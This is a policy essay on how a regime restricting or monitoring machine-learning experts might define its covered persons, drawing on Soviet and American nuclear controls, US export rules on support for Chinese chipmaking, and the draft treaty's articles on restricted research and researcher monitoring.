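# Defining which machine-learning experts a personnel control regime would cover

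## How nuclear weapons expertise and machine-learning skill are spread

A personnel control regime is a set of rules for licensing, vetting, monitoring or restricting people because of what they know or can do. Familiar examples come from nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union closely monitored its weapons scientists and limited their foreign travel, and the United States requires a background check before anyone may see its atomic secrets. Some people who want to halt or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI) now propose similar controls for experts in machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

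*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one such proposal, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Governments that signed it would interview people who have worked on prohibited AI research, or who work close to it now, and would monitor their employment. *Article IX*, a parallel version of the clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have governments monitor their whereabouts.

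A personnel control regime needs a definition of whom it covers, so that its administrators can decide whether a given engineer must register, sit for an interview or ask permission before changing jobs, and so that the engineer can find out in advance. The covered persons are the people to whom these duties apply, and the target group is the people whose work could defeat the regime's purpose. Ideally the two groups would be identical, but in practice a definition covers some people outside the target group and misses some within it.

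Two ratios measure a definition's errors. Recall is the share of the target group that the definition covers, and precision is the share of the people covered who belong to the target group. Suppose that 100 people could train a dangerous system, and that a rule covers 400 people, including 80 of those 100. Its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 20 per cent. It needlessly burdens 320 people and misses 20 it was meant to stop. A wider rule would probably cover some of the missing 20, but also many more harmless people.

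Precision also depends heavily on how rare the target group is among the people searched. *How much technical talent is there* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) searched 3.27 million employees of 403 consulting firms for people with machine-learning research skill, using keyword filters and language models to score their LinkedIn CVs. In a test on 585 CVs that human reviewers had rated, the method found 79 per cent of the people judged skilled and correctly passed over 92.6 per cent of the others. Its overall accuracy of 89 per cent implies that about a quarter of the people in the test were skilled. At that proportion, roughly four out of five people the method flags are skilled.

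In the firms, Schons and colleagues put the number of skilled people at about 1,121, or one employee in 2,900. A test with those error rates, applied to the whole workforce, would flag about 890 of the 1,121, along with about 242,000 other people. Less than half of one per cent of the people flagged would be skilled. The researchers did not test individuals this way; they used the scores to estimate totals for each firm. Before choosing any criterion, a drafter therefore has to know how many people are in the target group and how many others resemble them on paper.

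### What made nuclear experts easier to find

Soviet bomb designers all worked for the state, at a small number of sites. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* (Kosminsky, 1992), a Heritage Foundation paper written weeks after the Soviet collapse, counts up to ten formerly closed cities that made nuclear weapons and materials. These cities had code names such as Arzamas-16 and did not appear on official maps. Arzamas-16 alone had a staff of about 25,000 in the 1980s, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). Anyone who wanted a list of weapons scientists could start with the payrolls of a few institutes, and by early 1992 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was drawing up lists of the top scientists.

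Even when nuclear experts were known, they were not always tracked. *The Missing Link* (Zinberg, 1995), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes Soviet delegations at scientific meetings in which everyone could spot the KGB man. After that system ended, an agreement between the United States and the former Soviet states kept track of only several hundred nuclear scientists. Sergei Karaganov, the head of a Moscow institute whom Zinberg interviewed in 1994, said that Russia controlled its nuclear experts tightly but that people just beneath them could easily leave. This was a failure of recall, because the controls missed the people at this second level, who are the hardest to define.

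Because weapons material was scarce, controls on people could tolerate some failures. Zakharov, Sviridov and Akchurin (1996), writing from a Russian research institute, describe the production chain in *Status of Nuclear Weapons Complex in Near Abroad Countries*. A country can buy uranium ore, concentrate or even uranium tetrafluoride, a stable crystalline compound, from abroad. It must do every later step at home, beginning with turning the uranium into a gas for isotope separation. The plutonium route needs a reactor, and a reactor built to produce weapons plutonium is, in their view, unmistakable evidence of intent. A bomb takes four or five kilograms of plutonium, by Zinberg's figure, and a physicist who evaded every control would still arrive in Libya or Iran without it. This barrier was imperfect, as German authorities seized smuggled nuclear material four times between May and August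 1994.

AI has a rough counterpart in the specialised chips that training requires, but they leave a regime less room for error. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than the weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have looked for. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research takes relatively few chips.

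American law also restricted the knowledge itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and using that material for power. The only exception was data the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, while other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

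Scher and colleagues treat the Act as a precedent for controlling AI research, but acknowledge that a private person can create Restricted Data, even by accident, and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this doctrine violates the constitutional protection of speech. It might have ruled after the government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

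Secrecy made it easier to identify the people a nuclear personnel regime would cover. Only vetted people could lawfully see the weapons data, so the list of security clearances was also a list of those who knew it, apart from the few who might work it out alone. Clearance was a broad criterion, since many people who held one could not design a weapon, but the list already existed and was kept up to date.

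Machine-learning expertise would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons expertise. The experts work for private companies, universities and start-ups in many countries, and much of the research and code is public. The leading companies do guard their methods, but by Scher's estimate the open-source community is perhaps only several months behind them, and the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A clearance list of people who knew the current secrets might be out of date within a year, because people who had never been on it could have learned the same things.

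### Counting the bomb makers

Even with these advantages, estimates of the number of Soviet nuclear experts ranged from about a hundred to about a million. In January 1992 Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told a US Senate committee that a brain drain worried him more than the loss of weapons or materials. Zinberg reports that Gates was concerned about approximately 1,000 to 2,000 nuclear scientists who might emigrate or sell their know-how. Kosminsky cites the same testimony as saying that nearly one million people had some part in producing Soviet nuclear weapons, of whom one or two thousand could design them. Counting everyone who helped produce the weapons, rather than only those who could design them, made the total roughly 500 to 1,000 times larger.

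Most other estimates fall between these and vary with the skill in question. Kosminsky cites a figure of 3,000 to 5,000 people with experience of producing plutonium or enriching uranium. Archie Hamilton, speaking for the British government in the UK Parliament (1992), said that 10,000 to 15,000 scientists had some knowledge of weapons production but only 2,000 to 3,000 had access to the most sensitive information. Zinberg found that by 1995 estimates ranged from 2,000 to 6,000 and rose sharply when they included the engineers who assemble weapons.

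The National Research Council estimated that Russia alone had a core of 10,000 to 20,000 experts in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It reported another 40,000 to 50,000 people whose knowledge could interest a hostile state. Those numbers came from the International Science and Technology Center, which existed to pay weapons scientists for peaceful work and so had to decide who counted as one. A US audit later examined how well such payments reached real weapons scientists. About a decade after the Soviet collapse, a speaker at a US Senate hearing cited a Carnegie Endowment study that estimated there were 120,000 scientists and skilled personnel in Russia's nuclear cities.

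Robert Gallucci, a US assistant secretary of state in 1992, divided the same population into nested groups. He put the innermost group at probably no more than 100 to 200 people, who understood the whole process and could direct a programme from design to deployment. He estimated that around them were thousands with an intimate knowledge of some part of the weapon, such as the explosive lenses or the electrical components, then tens of thousands who worked on producing fissile material, and close to 100,000 people in all with support staff. Officials' estimates differ mostly because they counted different groups. Two officials who both counted people with design knowledge or the most sensitive information came within a factor of three of each other.

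A headcount of experts is still a poor guide to who is needed to build a bomb. Zakharov and colleagues estimate that a country needs approximately 1,300 engineers and 500 scientists, and that no more than 10 per cent of them should be nuclear specialists. They put this at "around 100" specialists, although a tenth of 1,800 is 180. On either figure, more than 1,600 members of the programme would be engineers and scientists from other fields, whom a definition based on nuclear expertise would not cover. Leaving them out would be acceptable, because the programme would still need both the specialists and the material.

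Zinberg argues that if five emigrating scientists go to work for Iran or Libya, it hardly matters whether 100 or 100,000 emigrated. No fixed ratio connects the number of experts with the number who will do harm, but a larger group takes a regime more work to monitor.

### Counting machine-learning people in rings

Scher and colleagues count the machine-learning population much as Gallucci counted bomb makers, in nested groups, each larger and less skilled than the one inside it. Their figures are from 2025.

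| Ring | Estimated size | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to develop a frontier model on a very large budget | Fewer than 150 | One executive's judgement in an interview |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; nobody has counted |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Names credited on six models, scaled up |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance figures |
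| Employees of the relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Total workforce of ten companies, about 896,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of courses and online platforms |

A frontier model is one of the most capable or compute-intensive AI models of its time, where compute means the computing power used to train or run it. The smallest estimate comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to spend a very large computing budget on building such a model.

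Luan's number is very close to Gallucci's 100 to 200. Perhaps every large technical enterprise has about that many people who can run all of it, or perhaps an experienced insider can only keep track of about that many names. Luan named no criteria, and he was describing only the people he would put in charge of an enormous budget, which leaves out the far larger number who could do useful work under them. His answer also depends on whom he knows, and he might not have thought of strong researchers at a Chinese company.

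The ring of 5,000 is the only one of the inner three for which anyone added up names. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a technical report or announcement that credits the people who worked on it. Scher and colleagues added up six of these lists: OpenAI's GPT-5 (470 names), Google's Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Meta's Llama 3 (559) and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 (199), Qwen3 (177) and Kimi K2 (168). The total was 2,708. They raised it to "on the order of 5,000" because Anthropic, xAI and some others publish no usable list. Nearly half of the ring is therefore an allowance for those companies.

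The lists overcount the people who know how to train a model. Companies publish them to give credit, which can go to people who tested the model, managed the project or worked on the product around it without knowing how to train one. The six lists also cover releases from early 2024 to the summer of 2025, so an engineer who changed companies in that time may appear on two of them.

The lists also leave people out. Each list covers one model, so it may omit colleagues at the same company who worked on something else. It may also omit contractors, and staff who left before the release and took their knowledge with them. Academics whose published ideas went into the model do not appear unless they also worked for the company. People on secret government projects, the group a treaty partner would most like to see, would not appear either.

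The author lists also do not measure the same thing. The Gemini 1.5 paper lists almost seven times as many names as the Kimi K2 paper. Google may well have used more people, but some of the gap must come from different habits about whom to credit. If a legal definition relied on author lists, those habits would affect who was covered, and a company could reduce the number of its staff covered by publishing a shorter list or none.

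If the short Chinese lists are anywhere near complete, a team of fewer than 200 people can train a model close to the frontier. That is about a ninth of the staff that Zakharov and colleagues thought a bomb required. If the target group is the 5,000, a definition that covered 90 per cent of them would be an excellent result, but it would still miss 500 people, enough for two teams of that size. Those people would have to find one another and would need a large supply of chips, but a regime that controlled only people would have very little margin.

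Estimates for the wider groups are less reliable. Conference attendance figures include students, recruiters and journalists, and if the total adds up attendance at each event, as such totals usually do, it counts a researcher who goes to three conferences three times. The hardware figure includes every employee of companies such as Samsung (263,000) and Huawei (208,000), most of whom have nothing to do with AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and think that the crucial hardware researchers may number only a few thousand.

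For basic skill, they cite the 4.8 million people who have taken computer scientist Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course and the 8 million users that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, had in April 2025. The two groups surely overlap, and neither figure measures ability. A user may have opened an account to download one file, and a student may have stopped after a week. As an upper bound, they also cite the 47 million professional software developers.

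The last ring is about a thousand times the size of the third, so a careless definition could cover far too many people. Suppose a legislature covered everyone with training in machine learning, that this meant only the 4.8 million people who took Ng's course, and that all 5,000 people in the target group were among them. Recall would be perfect, but precision would be only about 0.1 per cent. Soviet weapons work also had a huge outer ring, nearly a million people by Gates's count, but one state employed them and could watch them all if it chose, whereas the students of an online course have no common employer.

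### Skill outside the counted companies, and the shift since 2025

The rings also oversimplify by suggesting that skill falls off steadily from the centre. Schons and colleagues studied consulting firms, which none of the inner rings covers. Their central estimate was 1,121 skilled people, with a range from 252 to 3,165, and they found none in 126 of the 403 firms. That central estimate equals more than a fifth of the 5,000.

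Some of these people also showed their skill in practice. In a three-day trial, the researchers asked eight companies to build a method that makes a model forget selected data in stages and to fit it into an existing codebase. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical work on AI safety, and three scored above 90 per cent. A list of employees of well-known AI companies would have missed the people who did that work. The trial does not show that they could train a frontier model, which takes experience at a scale few consultants have worked at.

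The same study shows how counting experts by CV can go wrong. Its method found only nine machine-learning researchers at Anthropic, which had 2,000 employees. The study calls this count implausible and attributes it to tuning the method for consulting firms, where skilled people are rare, and to having only keyword searches for Anthropic, without the language models' reading of individual CVs. An error this large at one of the companies that matter most would make a definition unusable, and it came from assuming in advance how common experts would be.

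Newer estimates have not replaced the 2025 counts. Scher (June 2026) puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at "thousands or tens of thousands" and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. He uses the same rings, which by his reading range from thousands of people, if only the technical staff of frontier companies count, to tens of millions, if all software engineers do. His figure is several times larger than the 5,000 because he allows for relevant people outside the leading companies. Rules based on the lower number would be quite different from rules based on the higher one, and the evidence does not show which number is right.

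It is also becoming less clear that people are the right thing to count. In the summer of 2025 Schons and colleagues gave the same three-day task to two of the best AI systems of the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every run scored between 30 and 40 per cent, well short of a recommendation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own staff, reports that OpenAI's systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The staff still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up.

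If that division of labour lasts for a while, there are reasons both to narrow a definition and to widen it. The few who set direction matter more, since each commands more work. But someone from an outer ring with access to a good system can do what used to take a member of an inner one, so the target group spreads into the wider field. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty enters into force. He argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute before that point, and only compute after it.

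## Deciding what the rule is for and what it attaches to

Who the definition should cover depends on the regime's purpose. A government might want to stop research it has banned, check that other countries are keeping a treaty, prevent secrets from leaking, or keep skilled people from taking their know-how abroad. A proposal may pursue several of these aims, but each aim has its own target group.

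If the aim is to stop banned research, the target group is everyone who could do the research and would do it despite the ban. Scher names three likely kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and academics or others with few resources, some of whom might act out of ideology. He expects most people to stop once the work is a crime. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is roughly right, a definition based on skill alone would mostly cover people who had already stopped.

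Verifying a treaty involves other people. Inspectors want to know whether a secret project exists, and the best witness may be someone who could not train a model. Scher proposes that they interview officials as well as researchers, and Scher and colleagues suggest questioning technicians who have built data centres. Leading researchers matter partly because a rival government would grow suspicious if several of them left their ordinary jobs at once.

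A rule meant to prevent leaks covers whoever holds the secrets now, including a system administrator who can copy a company's training code but not a brilliant professor who has never seen it. A rule meant to keep know-how from moving could cover a researcher who left the field's leading company three years ago and holds no current secrets, but who knows how to run a large project.

That last aim raises the question of whether researchers could still travel and emigrate. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposed treaty, answered by pointing to US efforts to stop intelligence and military personnel from defecting to the country's enemies. But those people accepted secrecy and restrictions when they joined, and most machine-learning researchers have never worked for a government.

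### How heavy the duty is

The lighter a duty is, the more broadly a rule can define who must bear it. In the earlier example, 100 people could train a dangerous system, and a legislature might write a rule covering 4,000 to be sure of including them all. If the duty is to register, and registering takes an hour, the 3,900 harmless people lose 3,900 hours in total. That is about two years of one person's working time, a small burden in return for a complete list.

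Suppose that the same 4,000 people need a licence to keep working, and that officials refuse one applicant in ten at random because they cannot tell who is dangerous. About 390 harmless people lose their work, and about 90 of the 100 dangerous ones get a licence. Officials who could pick out the dangerous applicants would do better, but then the legislature could have written a narrower definition.

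Scher's 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban span this range. At the light end, officials explain the rules to researchers and tell them how to report violations. At the heavy end, researchers work in secured rooms without personal devices, on computers that inspectors monitor. He uses the term "high-risk" researchers at both ends, meaning those relatively likely to do significant banned research, either because their permitted work resembles it or because they have the expertise and resources. That definition is precise enough for choosing whom to inform about the rules, but a rule requiring people to work in secured rooms would need a much more precise one.

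Interviews and registration can burden researchers more than they first appear to. In the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state may oversee them to prevent misconduct. A Chinese engineer who has met American officials may come under suspicion at home, and the meeting gives a foreign intelligence service a chance to recruit the engineer. A government that compiled a register to send out guidance could later use it to refuse passports, so a broad definition is safe only if the law also limits what officials may do with the register.

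### Knowledge, post, access and act

A duty can attach to a person's knowledge, job, access or actions. The choice determines when the duty begins and ends, and what an official has to prove.

Of the four, knowledge is the closest to what worries advocates of personnel controls, but nobody can observe it directly or take it back. American export law faces this problem because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, says in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) that a person who has received controlled technology "retains knowledge" of it. The bureau therefore required no new licence for foreign staff who had lawfully received a technology before new controls took effect, unless they were going to receive something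 different. The draft agreement takes nearly the opposite approach and makes past work a reason to keep watching someone.

A person's post is much easier to check than their knowledge. American law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports each quarter, and nobody has to test whether they understand accounting. When they leave, the duty passes to their successors. Attaching a rule to a post suits duties that belong to the job, but it does little to control know-how, because engineers keep what they know after they resign.

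Access leaves a record because somebody has to grant it. Employees of American contractors must complete insider-threat training if they hold security clearances, whatever their job title. People still know what they saw after their access ends, so a rule based on access needs a look-back period that sets how long they stay covered.

An act-based rule needs no list of experts, because it applies only to people who do the prohibited act, whatever their skills. Its drafter has to describe the act clearly enough for people to recognise it before they do it, which the United States found difficult when it restricted work on Chinese chips.

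### The American rule on "support" for Chinese chipmaking

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Most applied to goods, but one applied to people, because a Chinese factory could buy equipment that American export law did not reach and then rely on Americans to deliver or maintain it.

The bureau built on an older prohibition that stops "U.S. persons" from supporting foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes without a licence. That prohibition defines support broadly enough to include any employment "you know may assist or benefit" such a programme. The bureau notified US persons that helping to supply or service a Chinese factory that made advanced chips could count as support and would now need a licence. The definition of a US person covered citizens, permanent residents,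 certain refugees and others with protected status, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States, regardless of skill.

The prohibition took effect on 12 October. Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, wrote that it could cover hundreds of Chinese-American technology executives and perhaps make them choose between their citizenship and their job. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, withdrew employees from China's leading memory chipmaker. Pan, Cao and Qu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, asked its US employees in an internal memo not to serve any customers in China, directly or indirectly, until further notice. The request included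 green card holders. The rule covered only factories making advanced chips, so ASML stopped a good deal of work that was still legal.

The bureau explained in guidance on 28 October that the control applied to people who authorise a shipment to an advanced factory, deliver the goods or service the equipment. It did not apply to clerical staff who arrange shipping or prepare financial documents, to people who merely carry out someone else's decision, or to development and production work with no direct link to supplying or servicing specific items, unless there was evidence that they knew of a violation. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* remarked that this "would have been a nice thing to know" on 7 October, or at least by 12 October. For the sixteen days from 12 October until the guidance came out, a shipping clerk with a green card had no official way to tell that the control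 did not cover her.

A year later the bureau narrowed the rule again. A commenter had pointed out that no ally had put similar limits on its own citizens. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had adjusted the control so as not to unduly undermine Americans' ability to work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. The text in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, exempts individuals who work for such companies, unless a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo holds a majority stake. In its example, a freelancer needs no licence for work on behalf of an allied company but needs one for the same kind of work on behalf of a company based elsewhere.

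The rule originally applied to particular acts, but it now depends heavily on the employer. Under this rule, an American can service a machine at an advanced Chinese factory for a Dutch firm without a licence, but needs one to do the same work for a Chinese firm, and the bureau would normally refuse it. The change fits the rule's purpose, because the American government worries less about a Dutch firm's service engineers, whom the Dutch government can also control, than about Americans who build up a Chinese company's own abilities.

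Another commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that companies unable to tell whether a factory was covered would abandon lawful sales or apply for licences they did not need. The bureau shared this concern, but replied that guidance had considerably reduced similar trouble under an earlier rule on military buyers and that it expected the same here. The prediction is plausible, but companies can check a factory's output against published technical limits, such as flash memory with 128 layers or more, whereas "research that advances AI" has no such numerical limit.

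### What the draft agreement bans and whom it watches

The draft agreement of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also starts with acts. Its Article VIII defines Restricted Research as research that would materially advance toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, or that would undermine verification of the agreement. The article lists four kinds:

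- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its capabilities or greatly cut the computing power it needs;
- ways of spreading training across many sites to escape monitoring;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. An international body would sort Restricted Research into Controlled Research, which governments must monitor, and Banned Research, which they must prevent. Researchers could ask that body where the boundary lies.

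Signatory governments must also not assist Banned Research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, among other things. Scher and colleagues made this list broad so that nobody could evade the ban by splitting a project between countries, for instance by having a company in one country hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The list resembles the American definition of support and would raise the same difficulty, since a lecturer who explains an efficient training method to students may be teaching Banned Research without ever having trained a large model.

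Article IX, on enforcement and verification, extends the draft's coverage from acts to people. Penalties still apply to those who do Restricted Research, but interviews and employment monitoring could apply to researchers who have "previously worked in Restricted Research topics" or now work in "adjacent areas". The draft offers interviews and monitoring as possible mechanisms and leaves the choice to the international body. It also proposes placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, a measure that attaches to the organisation and covers individuals only while they work there.

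The phrase "previously worked in" has no time limit. Read literally, it covers someone who published a paper on cheaper training in 2019 and now sells insurance, although the work was legal at the time. Scher explains that interviewers would want to know whether researchers had done restricted work after the ban began. Past work is therefore evidence of ability rather than guilt, and ability fades or goes out of date. A fixed look-back period would fit the rule's purpose better.

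The wording also covers more people than Scher and colleagues seem to want. Restricted Research includes chip design and manufacture, so "previously worked in" covers engineers who have worked on advancing either. Yet in their notes on Article IX, they treat monitoring chip engineers as an optional extra for states willing to pay for it. They suggest watching the chip companies instead, because a small group of rogue engineers would struggle to build a chip factory. A court or ministry applying the article would have to decide whether to follow the text or the notes.

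The earlier draft, written for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was broader than the November version. Its Article VIII restricted any improvement, however small, to the methods used to create frontier models if it would make AI more capable or efficient. It also restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Because the personnel clause takes its scope from the research clause, a logician who had worked on an old rule-based approach to AI would have been covered. Under the November version, she is covered only if her work would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification, or if someone decides that her field is adjacent.

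If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have had inspectors from a new international agency conduct the interviews. It also included monitoring of whereabouts, which the November version dropped. Location would probably reveal more about a secret project than employment does, since a scientist can stay on a university payroll while spending months at a remote site. But monitoring location is a far heavier burden on scientists because it continues outside work, and the records would make it easy to stop them from travelling. The book's draft also lists "restriction of movement" among the reprisals that governments may not take against whistleblowers.

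That draft also let the agency's director-general change the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency, but the change would need the approval of the agency's council to last beyond thirty days. Such speed may be necessary for a ban on acts, but under a clause that covers anyone who has ever worked on a restricted topic, a researcher could become a covered person overnight because of a paper from years before.

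### Where "adjacent" ends

Scher and colleagues let the signing governments decide which areas are adjacent to Restricted Research. The widest reading would cover everyone who uses the same methods. A team that trains a neural network to read X-rays uses many of the same techniques as a frontier laboratory, so this reading would cover people whose work Article VIII says governments should encourage. It would also raise the number of people covered from thousands towards millions.

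The clause on auditors contains a narrower test, which mentions projects that are difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research. This test would include a company that trains general-purpose models just below the legal limit but would normally exclude a hospital's X-ray project. Another option is to define adjacent work as Controlled Research, the legal but monitored category. Researchers could then look up their classification or ask the international body, and they would know that their status ends when they change projects. Either test would be easier to apply than a judgement about whole fields.

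The narrower tests would miss people the agreement is meant to stop. Scher and colleagues worry about new approaches to AI that a few researchers might develop on ordinary computers, and those researchers may work in a field nobody yet considers adjacent to AI. A definition wide enough to include them would cover much of computer science, and perhaps neuroscience and mathematics. Governments would also have an incentive to define experts narrowly among their own citizens and broadly among their rivals' citizens, which is a reason to put the test in the treaty itself.

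### The case for covering no individuals

Some of the best arguments for leaving individuals alone come from the proposal's own supporters. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement proposes to control AI development mainly through hardware, because software is hard to monitor. Scher estimates in his talk that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could track what leaves them. A large training run needs thousands of those chips, and a known organisation usually operates them. Monitoring chips, training runs and organisations would burden companies, but would not require a government to keep files on people because of what they know.

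Many other tools also work without a definition of an expert. Anyone can be a whistleblower, and a search warrant requires evidence about a particular suspect. Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find secret projects, and automated checks, such as software that reviews code, as the best for declared organisations. Interviews are easy to introduce, but they are not on his list of especially useful mechanisms. Intelligence agencies would still watch particular researchers, but they already do that without a treaty defining whom they may watch.

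Scher and colleagues reply that controlling chips is not enough, because algorithms improve even when the number of chips stays the same. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 12 after four years, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

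The true rate may be much higher. A December 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog argues that "catch-up" progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to match what others have already achieved, might be 60-fold. At that rate, work that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 17 after one year and less than one after two. Both rates come from a period when researchers could work freely, and a ban should slow progress.

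This is a good argument for banning some research, but a ban attaches to acts rather than people. To justify watching individuals, Scher and colleagues must also show that inspectors could not detect the research any other way. As some evidence for this, Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters. Scher would have inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. That would catch the results of secret research when somebody tried to use them, unless the users also had a secret data centre.

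The other reply is that few people have the skills, so keeping track of them is feasible. Even so, Scher describes verification of the research ban as one of the plan's weak points, and his list of methods as "to some extent a kitchen sink approach". The group is also small only if it is limited to people with proven frontier skills and does not include everyone in adjacent areas. A small group makes monitoring cheaper for the government but no less burdensome for the people monitored.

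Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, including "tracking researchers", for authoritarian ends. Scher's later paper adds political repression and the suppression of legitimate research to the dangers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, and that narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse. An open-ended word like "adjacent" fits poorly with narrow powers.

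Their answer also compares the whole agreement with no agreement. Someone drafting Article IX has to compare the agreement with and without the monitoring of individuals, and that difference is smaller because chip controls, auditors and a criminal ban would remain in either case. Monitoring individuals adds protection mainly against small groups who work outside any known organisation, on chips that nobody has found. Scher and colleagues' reason for watching chip companies rather than chip engineers could serve as a general test, under which the regime would cover individuals only where a small group could do the dangerous work by itself. Most chip engineers and most AI company staff would then owe no personal duties, but the regime would still cover people who could carry a frontier project to a secret site.

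## Covering people by experience of training frontier models

A secret frontier project would probably try to recruit people who had worked on an open one. The most direct way to describe these people is by their frontier training experience, meaning a substantive technical part in training a frontier model. This criterion excludes the millions who have only taken a machine-learning course, and documents can sometimes prove that someone meets it, because it concerns past work. But hundreds of people in very different jobs may work on one model, so a rule has to specify which jobs count.

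### Which jobs count

Engineers first collect text, code and other material, remove junk and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind to use. In pretraining, the model learns to predict that data. Researchers have to settle the model's design and size beforehand because they can rarely afford to repeat the run. Cluster engineers keep thousands of chips working on a single calculation, often for weeks, and recover the run when chips fail. Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training makes it useful by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for correct ones. Evaluators measure what the model can do during training and at the end.

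Pretraining and cluster engineering are the strongest candidates for experience that the rule should cover, because few people can practise them at full scale outside a handful of companies. A student can train a small model on one chip, but that doesn't teach them to handle the faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together. The rule should still distinguish between writing the software that coordinates training and replacing broken hardware, which many data-centre technicians can do.

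Post-training is a harder case because people can learn it cheaply on small models, so having done it at a leading company sets someone apart less. However, in their notes on the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues say that a research ban would have to cover advances in post-training and inference (running a finished model) as well as pretraining. A test limited to pretraining experience would miss many of the people who do this research.

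A rule also needs to distinguish between kinds of data work. The people who choose the data mixture know something valuable about how to make a capable model, but the contractors who write or grade sample answers usually do not. Because there are far more of these contractors, a rule that covered everyone who worked on data would be much less precise.

The case for covering evaluators is the weakest. People who test finished models for a government or a university learn what the models can do, which helps little in building one, and a regime meant to reduce danger should not discourage such testing. The exception is people who build the automatic graders that determine which answers earn a reward during post-training, because those graders are part of the training.

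### A sample test

A test that followed these choices might read:

> A covered person is anyone who, within the past five years, spent at least three months in total designing, building or running the training data, pretraining, training software or post-training of a general-purpose AI model whose developer used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step. The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold comes from the draft agreement, which would prohibit new training runs above that level. It would have covered the teams behind DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), two models that Scher and colleagues call near-frontier in 2025. The five years and the three months are placeholders. The three-month minimum excludes people who helped only briefly, and the list of tasks excludes managers, lawyers and product staff who had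 no technical part in the training.

The phrase "the model's developer used" means that the test counts all the computing power the developer itself used on a model. This covers OpenAI's post-training specialists but not a hobbyist who downloads gpt-oss-120B and fine-tunes it over a weekend. Post-training often takes much less computing power than pretraining, so a test that counted only the stage a person worked on would miss many post-training specialists. A test that counted all the computing power behind a model, whoever used it, would cover the hobbyist, because gpt-oss-120B is above the limit.

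Excluding the computing power used to train the original model also leaves a loophole, because a company could start from someone else's published model and do only post-training itself. Scher and colleagues fear innovations that make much better use of post-training. If such an innovation arrived, the drafter would have to count that inherited computing power for organisations, though perhaps still not for hobbyists.

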